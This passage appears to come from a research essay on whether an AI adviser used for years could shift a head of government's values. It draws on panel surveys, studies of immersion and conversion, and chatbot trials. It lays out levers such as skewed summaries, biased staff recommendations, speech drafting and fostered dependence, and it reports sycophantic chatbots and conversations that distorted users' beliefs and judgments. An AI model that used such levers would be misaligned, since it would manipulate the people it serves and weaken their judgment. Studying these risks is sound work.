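The effect can be large. If the updating model were true, nobody would have a baseline and every real change would last. If people's real positions also shifted by about a third of a standard deviation every two years, and noise accounted for a bit under 30 per cent of the variation in answers, as is typical of these surveys, the equation would give a φ of about 0.57. An estimate in that range therefore shows that lasting change is small compared with noise, but it doesn't show that people have fixed baselines.

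Because α absorbs movement that everyone shares, φ also has the same blind spot as rank-order stability.

In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted each model to all three answers together instead of predicting only the last. They treated each question in each of the three groups as a separate case, which gave 536 item-panels. After a penalty for complexity, the settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and the updating model in 16 per cent. In the rest, the difference was too small to favour either model.

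Only the questions about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home favoured updating in all three groups. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun someone buys stays in the house until they get rid of it. At the other extreme, 91 per cent of cases on social trust favoured the settled model.

Vaisey and Kiley note that their test can detect whether anyone changed lastingly within four years, but not how many people did. They add that settled attitudes might still change if circumstances did, although the circumstances that had this effect in their data seemed to be rare and mostly major public events.

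### Lersch's opposing result

Two years later, Lersch (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Change in personal culture over the life course*. He used six long-running panel surveys from Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar things. In his model, each person has their own starting point and their own straight-line trend, which can rise, fall or stay flat, with temporary ups and downs around it.

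This model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures (69 per cent), the settled model for 112, and the updating model for none. Lersch concludes that adults do change persistently as they move through life, although the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

One team found settled dispositions in 71 per cent of cases, while Lersch found lasting change in 69 per cent. Much of the conflict comes from the length of the studies. The American groups answered three times in four years, whereas Lersch's panels ran for between 3 and 36 years. A slow drift that is invisible over four years can be clear over twenty. Their definitions of change also differ. In the updating model, each answer is a new random step from the last one, which doesn't look much like steady movement in one direction over many years.

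Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides were mostly answering the wrong question. Both sorted survey questions by whether they showed any lasting change, but the result depends on the sample size, the number of answer options and the length of the panel. Kiley and Vaisey's own first study had found at least some updating on most questions. Edelmann and colleagues instead set out to measure how much people change.

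They combined the data from both sides, 609 questions in seven surveys from five countries, and divided the variation in answers into lasting differences between people, lasting change within people, and temporary fluctuation. Their measure, ω (omega), leaves out the fluctuation:

ω = lasting change ÷ (lasting change + lasting differences between people)

If differences between people account for 60 per cent of all variation and change accounts for 6 per cent, ω is 6 ÷ 66, or about 9 per cent. The median ω across the 609 questions was 9.4 per cent, and the highest was 26 per cent. Questions about particular leaders, life satisfaction and people's finances ranked near the top. Questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties, which are closer to what most people mean by values, ranked near the bottom.

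When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview, ω usually fell, so longer panels reveal more change. Questions with more answer options also showed more change, perhaps because people who change their answers tend to go from "agree" to "strongly agree", which a yes-or-no question can't record.

They describe lasting change as common but generally small. It is small relative to the differences between people, so individuals may still move noticeably. Suppose everyone drifts steadily over the course of a panel by one standard deviation of the differences between people, half of them up and half down. Each person stays within half a standard deviation of her own midpoint, and her average squared distance from it is 1/12 of the variance between people. That gives an ω of (1/12) ÷ (1 + 1/12), or about 8 per cent, close to the typical figure. The real drift is presumably smaller,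 because the fitted lines will have picked up some noise. Edelmann and colleagues also report that people in Lersch's data changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. That is hard to reconcile with a large drift unless rises and falls cancel in the average, but an ω of 9 per cent can't rule out a large drift.

The fluctuations were much larger than the lasting change. They typically made up 22 to 37 per cent of all variation, which would make it hard to detect lasting change in one leader. Suppose she answers a single question on taking office and again ten years later. If fluctuation is 30 per cent of the variation, her two answers will differ by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation about a third of the time, even if she hasn't changed. Combining many questions into a scale would make lasting change easier to detect, and so would asking her every year.

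### Graduates change less

Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans with and without a college degree. On more than 80 per cent of the 183 questions, lasting change made up a smaller share of the variation among graduates. Most gaps were under two percentage points, but on whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, ω was almost four times as high for people without a degree.

College may make people's views more stable, or people with stable views may be more likely to finish college. The groups also differ in age and social class. Still, heads of government are usually graduates who have thought about politics for decades, so their views, at least on politics, are probably more stable than most people's.

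### Do life events cause the change?

Lersch attributes the changes he found to new roles and surroundings, such as a new job or a first child. But he used age as a stand-in for everything that happens to people over the years, and did not measure these events directly. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, tested this explanation with four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. He studied the effects of marriage, first parenthood, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement on 40 measures of political views.

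People who marry differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Keskintürk compared the change in people who had gone through an event with the change over the same years in similar people who had not, or not yet. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 43 of the 240 estimates were distinguishable from zero, and most of those were small too.

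Starting a first job was the main exception. It moved views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction, and made people less trusting. The effects were larger for people who started work young, which may have more to do with growing up than with work. A first job moved views on whether foreigners should have the same chances as citizens by 0.13 among people with little interest in politics, but had no effect on those views among people very interested in politics.

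Individuals' views did change. Keskintürk fitted a trend to each person's answers, and a third of these trends covered more than a quarter of the scale, though some of that is noise. Life events didn't explain the changes. He notes that their effects may be larger than they look, because marriage, for example, could make some people more conservative and others less so, which would average out to zero. He also studied political views, and party loyalties may override personal experience more in politics than elsewhere.

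### Rarely happens and can't happen

Edelmann and colleagues offer two explanations for why adults change so little. Situations that produce lasting change may be rare in adult life, or adults may meet them often enough but have become less able or less willing to change. An AI that advised someone for ten years could create such situations every day if they are only rare, but it would fail if adults are unable to change.

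Panel surveys can't easily show whether adults' values are fixed or could change if their circumstances did, because people with steady lives would give steady answers in both cases. A survey that asked adults every two years which languages they spoke would also find almost no change. Most of them live among people who speak their language and have no reason to learn another, so we would learn little about whether they could.

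A panel survey would also be unlikely to reveal a change in only a few people. Suppose one adult in a thousand spends years with a single adviser who persistently tries to change their values and always succeeds. The 2,259 people who answered the abortion question would include about two such adults, too few to stand out among the 257 who switched answers between the first two interviews for all sorts of reasons. Someone whose life is changing drastically may also stop answering the survey. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that their method will underestimate lasting change if the same thing causes people to drop out and to change.

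Many panel respondents already have a constant adviser in their husband or wife, who is usually trusted and often has opinions about what matters. Marriage still had almost no average effect in Keskintürk's data, which counts against the idea that daily contact alone greatly changes people. But different spouses encourage different views, so their influence could cancel out in an average, and people tend to marry someone who already agrees with them about a good deal. Few spouses spend ten years trying to move their partner's values towards a chosen end, and those who do face their partner's reaction every day.

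Among the exceptions in the surveys, views on gay rights changed lastingly when politicians whom people already followed repeated the same new message for years, and churchgoing lasted when the people around a person supported it. A trusted adviser who is consulted daily could provide both a steady message and a kind of company. Even so, Kiley and Vaisey estimate that at most about 5 per cent of people changed lastingly on any one question within the four years, so the typical adult did not, even under the strongest influences of ordinary life.

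These surveys suggest that a leader's values are unlikely to drift far by accident. If a head of government's priorities changed in many parts of her life over ten years, that would be unusual enough to need an explanation, though holding office could be one. The surveys are much weaker evidence of what a deliberate effort to change her values could achieve. Better evidence on that comes from people whose surroundings changed almost completely, such as converts, migrants and captives, and few of them answer the General Social Survey while the change is happening.

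## Records of long immersion: colleges, migration, religious groups and captivity

Researchers have followed people whose surroundings changed almost completely, including students at an isolated college, migrants, recruits to a new religion and prisoners of war. Because nobody assigned them to these situations at random, some may have differed from other people beforehand, and any estimate of how the surroundings affected them has to allow for that.

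### Bennington College

In 1934 the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb took a job at Bennington, a new experimental women's college in Vermont. Converse's memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb* describes students from wealthy and often deeply conservative families who arrived during the Depression, when many Americans were interested in radical reform. Newcomb had joined the Socialist Party a few years earlier and organised student political groups at the college, so he was part of the influence on students that he set out to measure.

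He followed the students through their degrees and found that they moved steadily towards more liberal views. The best-known figures in his book *Personality and Social Change* (1943) come from the presidential election of 1936. Among first-year students, 62 per cent preferred the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 15 per cent of third- and fourth-year students. About 30 per cent of the third- and fourth-year students preferred the Socialist or the Communist.

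The students who changed most were those most involved in college life and most respected by the others. Newcomb thought that liberal views were associated with status at Bennington, and that students who wanted to belong had a reason to adopt them. Students who stayed conservative often still cared most about their families' approval.

Around 1960 Newcomb went back to the same women, now in middle age. Converse calls the stability of their views impressive, and says it was as clear among those who had changed at college as among those who had arrived liberal. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a plan to interview about 400 of them a third time in the 1980s. Those interviews found that the women were still more liberal than comparable women their age, half a century after college.

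Newcomb attributed this persistence to the surroundings the graduates later chose. They married men and made friends who shared their new politics, so for decades the people closest to them agreed with what they had learned at Bennington. If he was right, the change from four years of college had to last on its own only long enough to affect whom a woman married. Causation also runs the other way, because a woman who chooses a husband for his politics must already hold her own fairly firmly.

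Age is the main reason to doubt that the result applies to a head of government. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, by Krosnick and Alwin, used American election surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 1956 and 1980. It found evidence that political attitudes are easy to change in late adolescence and early adulthood and much harder to change soon afterwards. Bennington's students were in that early age range, and their views may have stayed stable later as much because they grew older as because of their husbands.

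Newcomb also measured political attitudes, which are narrower than values. A student who came to support trade unions and poor relief may have cared about fairness all along and learned for the first time how other people lived. There is a little evidence on values themselves from another college. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Class Notes* (1976) reported on a researcher who followed the men of Dartmouth's class of 1940 into later life, compared them with two younger classes, and concluded that graduates' values do change noticeably in adulthood. This is a second-hand report, and the surveys in the last section suggest that such changes are usually modest.

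### Migrants

Migration changes more of an adult's life at once than college does, and it also happens to people well past 22. Psychologists have measured migrants' values with Schwartz's questionnaires. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues surveyed Polish newcomers to Britain within three months of arrival, then nine and eighteen months later. They analysed the 151 of the original 418 participants who stayed in Britain and completed all three surveys.

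The study was designed to separate two reasons why migrants' values might resemble those of their new country. People might choose a country that suits them (self-selection), or they might take on its values after they arrive (socialisation). The Polish and British populations differed on eight of the ten values. Soon after arriving, the migrants already differed from people of similar age in Poland on six of those eight, in the British direction.

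The migrants' values then moved further toward those of people in Britain, with the overall gap on the researchers' measure falling from 0.31 at the first survey to 0.26 at the second and 0.16 at the third. Only two individual values changed by more than chance would explain. In the table, a score of zero means a value matters to someone as much as her values do on average.

| Value | People in Poland | Migrants on arrival | Migrants 18 months later | People in Britain |
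|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

Learning British values doesn't fully explain either change. The migrants' self-direction rose past the British level. Bardi and colleagues suggest that they may have overcompensated in trying to fit in, or that they found more chances to live independently and came to value this more. The importance they gave to power started well below the level in both Britain and Poland, so its rise brought them closer to both. Some of them may have been returning to normal after an unusual few months.

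The changes were still large for adults. Self-direction rose by about a third of a standard deviation in a year and a half, much faster than the average drift in the long panel surveys. The overall gap might also have closed for reasons not reflected in those two values.

The University of Helsinki's *inpres project* has an advantage over the Polish study because its researchers measured people before they moved. They followed Ingrian Finns, whose families had lived in Russia for generations, as they migrated to Finland. In one study, 145 migrants answered the same questions about their values before and after moving, roughly 19 months apart. Universalism and security became more important to them, while power and achievement became less important.

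This average change fitted Schwartz's circle reasonably well, since universalism lies opposite power and achievement. Moving to Finland changed what many people cared about, but in very different ways. Any two migrants' patterns of change shared only 2 per cent of their variance, a correlation of about 0.14.

Comparisons of people at a single date suggest a larger effect of the new country than these studies do. Rudnev (2014), in *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants*, argues that migrants' values are highly likely to change after they move. His evidence is that their values are related to those common both where they live now and where they were born. The Polish results show the problem with this evidence, since people who choose a country partly for its values will resemble their new neighbours even if they never change.

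### Adaptation without a persuader

Nobody was trying to give most of these migrants new values. Their priorities adjusted as their circumstances changed. The Ingrian Finns, for example, became more concerned about security. Bardi and colleagues attribute this to the insecurity of being a migrant. They don't think the migrants learned it from their hosts, because security isn't especially important to people in Finland.

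Socialisation lies somewhere between adaptation and persuasion. A newcomer's colleagues may never argue for independence, but they admire it and explain things in terms of it. An adviser could influence someone in the same way. Researchers can distinguish socialisation from adaptation by asking whether people moved towards what those around them value or towards what their own circumstances reward. In the Polish study, the answer is unclear for both of the values that changed.

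Two other studies by Bardi and colleagues help to show how much of a person's life has to change before their values do. Police recruits already had values that suited the job early in their training, and the fit did not improve during the course. Psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than business students did, but this gap already existed among applicants 8 to 11 months before term began. Over the three years of the degree, neither group moved significantly towards the values of its future profession. Some students' values did change in line with their career plans. Psychology students who expected to go into management, for example, came to care more about power, but it is unclear whether the plan or the value changed first.

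Bardi and colleagues conclude that values change to fit a new setting when it affects most parts of a person's life. A police recruit who values independence can still pursue it at weekends, whereas a migrant has a new job, new friends, a new language and a new health service. Three studies of different groups can't establish this firmly, but an earlier study by Bardi, Lee and colleagues also found that people whose lives had changed more showed more change in their values.

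This matters for the head of government because an adviser alone changes only one part of her life. She still has her family, party and friends, and can keep pursuing loyalty or kindness with them whatever the adviser encourages in the office.

The Polish migrants also provide evidence that changes in beliefs can change values. *The Temporal Reciprocity of Values and Beliefs* (2011) tested whether the values of 172 of them predicted later changes in their general beliefs about the world, and whether their beliefs predicted later changes in their values. It found both patterns, depending on the value. This kind of analysis can't rule out a third factor that changed both. But the result gives some support to the earlier suggestion that an adviser could make a leader care less about loyalty just by describing cases where loyalty had done harm.

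None of these studies shows whether the migrants' changes would last if they returned home. Of the 214 Poles who answered the last survey, 40 had gone back to Poland, but the analysis left them out. Their answers would have been a small but direct test.

### The Unification Church

Religious groups try to change people's values, and in the 1970s many parents, journalists and politicians believed that some groups could do so almost at will. The most famous example was the Unification Church, whose members regard its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as the Messiah. Young people left good careers to sell flowers on the street and agreed to marry strangers whom Moon had chosen for them. Newspapers called this brainwashing. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up the faith.

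The sociologist Eileen Barker studied how the church's British members had joined. She interviewed a random sample of them, usually for at least eight hours each, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. According to BRIN, a British database of religious statistics, her questionnaires covered 224 members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend.

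In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) reports that she tracked more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent resisted the pressure to join, and most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator's review of her book (1984) reported that 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later.

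An American study of the same church had similar results. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, tested people going through a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71 per cent left, and in the end 9 per cent joined. The people who stayed past the first weekend liked the group more and accepted more of its teaching than those who left. Among those who stayed, the eventual joiners had weaker personal ties outside the group than the people who dropped out later, but they did not believe its teaching more or feel closer to the group.

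This result matters because it suggests that belief brought people in and a lack of other company kept them there. But it rests on few people. Barker puts the number of potential converts in Galanter's study at 104, so about nine joined.

Hosts never left a guest alone and showered guests with compliments (one told Barker that she had a beautiful nose). Nine guests in ten still went home, so the church's methods were not irresistible. The people at the workshops had already agreed to come, so they were presumably more open than the far larger number who walked past the recruiters in the street.

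Critics of the movement drew the opposite lesson from the same figures. They argued that 4 per cent is a lot of people to become full-time missionaries after a weekend workshop. They had a point, since 40 people in a thousand reorganising their lives around a new faith shows that some people can be changed deeply. No study of AI persuasion has come close to changing anyone's life that much. Those recruits may already have been looking for a new faith or something like it, as Barker thought many were. The London workshops may also have been gentler than the church's camp in California, which critics regarded as its most systematic and effective recruiting operation.

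Keeping members proved harder than recruiting them. Barker reports that a large majority of the first generation born to members have since left. These children heard the church's teaching from their parents from birth, a longer and more intimate exposure than any adviser could have with an adult. Most of them also lived in open societies, where schools, neighbours and television showed them other ways to live.

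Force also worked badly as a way to get people out of the movement. Barker found that kidnapped members often went back more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

### Prisoners in Korea and China

Captors can control nearly everything a prisoner hears and does. The word "brainwashing" entered English in the early 1950s to describe what Chinese communists were supposedly doing to their prisoners. Two Americans did the classic studies. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American soldiers in 1953 as they came home from Chinese-run camps in North Korea. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform" in China, and described them in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961).

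Schein described a programme that worked mainly by breaking up the prisoners' social ties. The Chinese separated officers from enlisted men and moved anyone who emerged as a leader. They encouraged informers, so that men stopped confiding in one another. Prisoners said that cheerful letters from home went missing while bad news arrived. Compulsory lectures were followed by group discussions, and men had to write out answers and criticise themselves in front of others. Demands started small, perhaps with copying out a harmless statement, and grew.

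Many prisoners complied to some degree. A study for the American army classed about 15 per cent of the returned prisoners as collaborators and about 5 per cent as active resisters. Most of the rest tried to stay out of trouble. Using a stricter standard, a defence department committee found that 192 of roughly 4,400 returned prisoners, about 4 per cent, were suspected of serious offences against their comrades or their country.

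Far fewer prisoners changed sides. Of the 23 Americans who at first refused to go home, two changed their minds within weeks and 21 went to China, though most of the 21 later left. Collaborators outnumbered apparent converts by about 30 to one on the army's figures and eight to one on the committee's. As an earlier section described, Mercier doubts that even the 23 were sincere. More than a third of the Americans taken prisoner in Korea had died, most in the first year, so prisoners had good reason to sign statements they did not believe.

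Compliance did sometimes come with a change in belief, though. Henry Segal, a psychiatrist who examined the returning prisoners, reported that many had come to think better of the Chinese, and that some thought communism might suit Asia even though it would never work in America. Their attitudes toward a distant place had changed, but their idea of a good life at home had not. This is roughly what the theory of vigilance would predict, since the men had known little about China beforehand and a lot about America.

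The Westerners Lifton studied had a more intense experience. They were missionaries, doctors, teachers and businessmen held in Chinese prisons, often for years. Each lived in a small cell with Chinese prisoners who were themselves trying to reform, and who denounced him for hours to make him confess to being a spy. He received leniency if his confession was good enough. Almost all confessed to something. On release most were confused, and a few sounded like sincere converts.

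When Lifton visited many of them again three or four years later, most had moved back towards their earlier outlook, though some still carried doubts or guilt from prison. A few kept more of the new outlook, including a Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon, who still defended much of what his captors had taught him. Schein, who also studied American civilians released from Chinese prisons, came to think that a new outlook survives only if the people around someone afterwards support it. The Bennington graduates had that support, but the former prisoners went home to families, churches and colleagues who thought communism was evil.

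Where the captives were held also matters. The soldiers in Korea lived among other Americans, most of whom thought the lectures were ridiculous. Lifton's prisoners had no such company, and the people who argued with them in the cell often half believed their own arguments. Lifton's prisoners came out more changed than the soldiers, although they were also treated worse and there were far fewer of them.

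### What recurs when change lasts

Four conditions come up repeatedly in these records. An AI adviser could supply some of them by itself.

| Condition | Where it appears | What an AI adviser could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Prison camps and cells; workshops where guests were never alone | Choose what to include in its own summaries and answers |
| New relationships | Bennington classmates, then husbands and friends; fellow church members; cellmates | Be one new confidant |
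| A new role | Campus leader, migrant worker, missionary | Very little |
| Repeated public commitment | Campus politics, preaching in the street, confession before a group | Draft the words and suggest the occasion |

Control of information has the worst record of any condition when it is the only one a persuader fully achieves. The Chinese army controlled what its prisoners heard more completely than any adviser to a democratic leader is likely to, and most of the prisoners went home with their convictions intact. But a prisoner knows that his captor is choosing his news, while a leader who asks for a morning summary may not think of the summary as someone else's selection. We can therefore learn little from the camps about control that nobody notices.

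Relationships seem to matter more. They distinguish the Bennington graduates, whose views lasted, from the prisoners, whose views mostly didn't, and in Galanter's small sample they separated the people who joined from those who left. A single conversational adviser can be a companion, but it can't be a circle of like-minded friends. A person's spouse and friends can also object when she changes, and an adviser has no direct way to stop them.

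Unlike migrants and prisoners, a leader appoints many of the people around her. If she asks her AI adviser which candidates would work well with her, and its answers lean slightly towards one kind of person, after some years her cabinet and private office could agree with the adviser about nearly everything. Newcomb's graduates similarly tended to choose husbands who shared their views. Her staff may also use the same system to prepare what they tell her, in which case several people could repeat its emphasis without anyone having planned it.

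An AI adviser has the least influence over a leader's role, because the role comes with her office. It could do more through public commitment, since she already has an audience. If it drafted a hundred speeches for her about order and strength, she could end up defending those words to people who remember them. The prisoners' confessions seem to have had little lasting effect, probably because everyone knew they were forced. The leader would have given her speeches freely, so they would be harder to disown.

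Even all four conditions together don't guarantee lasting influence. Children of Unification Church members lived under most of them from birth, and most of those children left. They also had somewhere else to go. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing, if the term is useful at all, describes how groups keep members by making it hard to leave, and explains little about how they recruit them. An AI adviser that a leader had used for ten years to keep her papers, draft her letters and talk through her worries would also be hard to give up, even if nobody had designed it that way.

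## Studies of people who use an AI adviser for days or months

ChatGPT is only about four years old, so nobody has spent ten years with an AI adviser. In the closest experiments, researchers had people talk to a chatbot repeatedly for days or weeks and then looked for changes.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial released in September, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. One group's chatbot kept no information between sessions. Another group's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

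In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery by comparing four groups of American adults. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks, one with a chatbot that agreed with them, one with a neutral chatbot and one with a chatbot that challenged them. The fourth group used no chatbot.

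*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers assigned them to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

| Trial | People analysed | Length | What the researchers tracked | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 daily sessions | closeness, perceived competence, disclosure, willingness to follow advice | measured only before the trial |
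| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | preferred adviser, satisfaction with social life, intellectual humility | no values questionnaire reported |
| Shi and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | preferred confidant for personal issues | no values questionnaire reported |

So we can't tell from these trials whether anyone's values changed. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to measuring this. Before the trial, they gave participants a ten-question version of Schwartz's survey and a questionnaire about moral concerns. For the third group, about a third of the participants, they gave the chatbot a plain-English summary of each person's answers. This group talked to the chatbot for five days, but the researchers did not ask them the ten questions again at the end.

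Intellectual humility, people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong, was the closest thing to a value that Ibrahim and colleagues tracked. Three weeks of flattery had no detectable effect on it compared with the neutral chatbot (d = 0.01).

### Closeness grows with use

Akbulut and colleagues measured closeness by asking participants which of seven pictures best showed their relationship with the chatbot. The average answer rose from roughly 3.9 to 4.5 over the five days, or about 0.15 points a session. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice.

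Personalisation did not change how fast closeness or perceived competence grew. At the start, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice, but the gap had narrowed by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that a chatbot seems presumptuous if it appears to know someone it has only just met, though the personalised chatbots also had different instructions.

This agrees with the experiments on policy opinions, where personalisation added little to persuasion. A head of government might come to feel close to her adviser just by using it often. But giving a system a summary of four short conversations is a poor test of what it could do with ten years of her letters and worries.

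Every group in the DeepMind trial used a chatbot, so some of the growth could come from participants getting used to the study. The three-week trial had a similar result, though. Participants with the flattering and the neutral chatbots felt slightly more understood as the weeks went on, although the researchers wiped the chat history after each session. Their other ratings, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly.

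### Turning to AI instead of people

In the month-long trial, the share of participants who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Participants could pick both. The change depended on what they had been discussing.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
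|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Whatever they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who spent the month on non-personal topics hardly changed, so the others probably didn't change just because a month had passed. The middle row is most relevant to a working politician, because nobody told those participants to confide in ChatGPT. If the result holds for her, she could start confiding in an adviser she uses freely without anyone planning it.

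Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. People who had wanted a human but got the AI also shifted towards AI, although on most measures they rated the conversation no better than others rated talking to a stranger.

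Flattery strengthens this preference a little. In the three-week trial, people still leaned towards friends and family over the AI for personal advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among people who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one (d = 0.19). The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social life (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). In a separate experiment, people tried all three styles, and 54.6 per cent picked the flattering chatbot. They were especially likely to say it understood them best.

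These are changes in where people say they would take their problems, which may differ from where they actually take them. Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in the time people spent with others. The researchers also analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the month-long trial, and people who disliked daily chats with a machine were presumably more likely to be missing from the analysis.

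The preference still matters for values because, in the records of long immersion, relationships seemed to help changes last. A leader who stops talking to her husband about her doubts loses someone who would notice if she changed. The advice she gets instead may also be skewed, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot's advice focused more on the user and less on other people than the other chatbots' advice did.

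### Distorted judgments in real conversations

Researchers pay trial participants to discuss set subjects. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what people do unprompted, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude and also published its own summary of the results.

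They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, act in ways that don't fit her values, or make value judgments that aren't her own. To illustrate the last, they imagine someone who thinks a forest matters, talks to an AI about a plan to clear it, and comes to say that economic needs should override the environment, without noticing any pressure. In practice, they counted a conversation as having potential for "value judgment distortion" when the user handed a moral question to the AI. For instance, Claude might tell someone that a partner was "toxic" or what to prioritise in a relationship.

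| Potential distortion of | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind appeared in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. The rate was about 9.5 per cent for conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 3 per cent for those on law and government, and almost zero for those on software. If a head of government had ten average conversations a day for ten years, about 17 of the 36,500 would have a severe potential to distort a value judgment. A head of government's conversations might not be average, though, since Anthropic says the patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly ask for guidance on personal and emotional decisions.

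Claude usually did not push users in a particular direction. According to Anthropic, users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer with little resistance. In some conversations, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, and Claude added instructions on when to send them. Sharma and colleagues note that some British MPs already seem to use AI for speeches.

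Some people appear to have acted on these conversations. In about 50 instances, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false accounts of events, and told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes". Some of these users seem to have ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements as a result. Most kept their false beliefs. In about 50 other instances, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it at once, including one who said "it wasn't me".

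People gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. They gave one less often than usual if they seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that wasn't really theirs. But those who had acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings. So people can sometimes tell afterwards that a judgment was not their own, but they may never find out that a belief was false.

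### Why these records can't establish cause

A person who asks Claude to confirm that her neighbours are spying on her may already have believed it for months. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they don't know what she believed before or whether she still believed it a week later. They also can't say what she would have believed if she had talked to a friend instead.

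Users showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, and the potential for distortion rose with vulnerability. The chatbot may be making vulnerable people worse, or people in a crisis may be more likely both to consult it and to go wrong anyway. Conversations with potential for distortion also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But that trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and Anthropic can't tell whether the cause was the models, the users or the way people give feedback. Another limitation is that a Claude model classified the conversations, although the researchers checked its classifications against human judgments.

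Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment inauthentic when it departs from the person's own values. If an adviser changed the head of government's values over several years, her judgments would match her new values, and even a perfect version of this test would miss the change. The test could only detect an early stage, when she still says things she doesn't quite mean.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites case studies in which months of chatbot use led people to do things that caused real harm in their lives, and research on chatbots that reinforce delusions. These cases are worrying, but we can't tell from them how common such harm is, because researchers hear mainly about people for whom something has already gone badly wrong.

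### How small shifts could add up

Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated distortions compound. To work out what that would take, suppose each conversation with the adviser moves a person's score on some value by e, always in the same direction, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation.

After the first conversation the shift is e. By the second, re is left and the conversation adds another e, making e + re. After the third it is e + re + r²e, and so on. The sum is

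shift after n conversations = e × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the shift approaches

e ÷ (1 − r)

Say that e is 0.1 standard deviations, half of what researchers usually call a small effect.

| Share surviving to the next conversation (r) | Limit (standard deviations) | Conversations needed to reach 90% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 3 or 4 |
| 80% | 0.5 | about 10 |
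| 95% | 2.0 | about 45 |
| 99% | 10 | about 230 |

How much of a shift survives can matter far more than how persuasive any one conversation is. Doubling the effect of each conversation doubles the limit on the total shift, while raising the share that survives until the next conversation from 50 to 95 per cent multiplies that limit by ten. Most studies measure only the effect just after a conversation.

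The limit also depends on how often people talk to the adviser, because r is the share of a change that survives from one conversation to the next. If 95 per cent survives a day, about 70 per cent survives a week. Someone who used the same adviser weekly would therefore approach a limit of 0.33, compared with 2.0 for daily use.

The two models of how adults change imply different values of r. In the settled dispositions model, almost none of a shift survives the two years between surveys. In the active updating model, all of it does, so r is 1 and shifts can add up without limit. The experiments on values don't narrow r down much, since one shift faded within a single task and another was still there after four weeks.

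### Testing the assumptions

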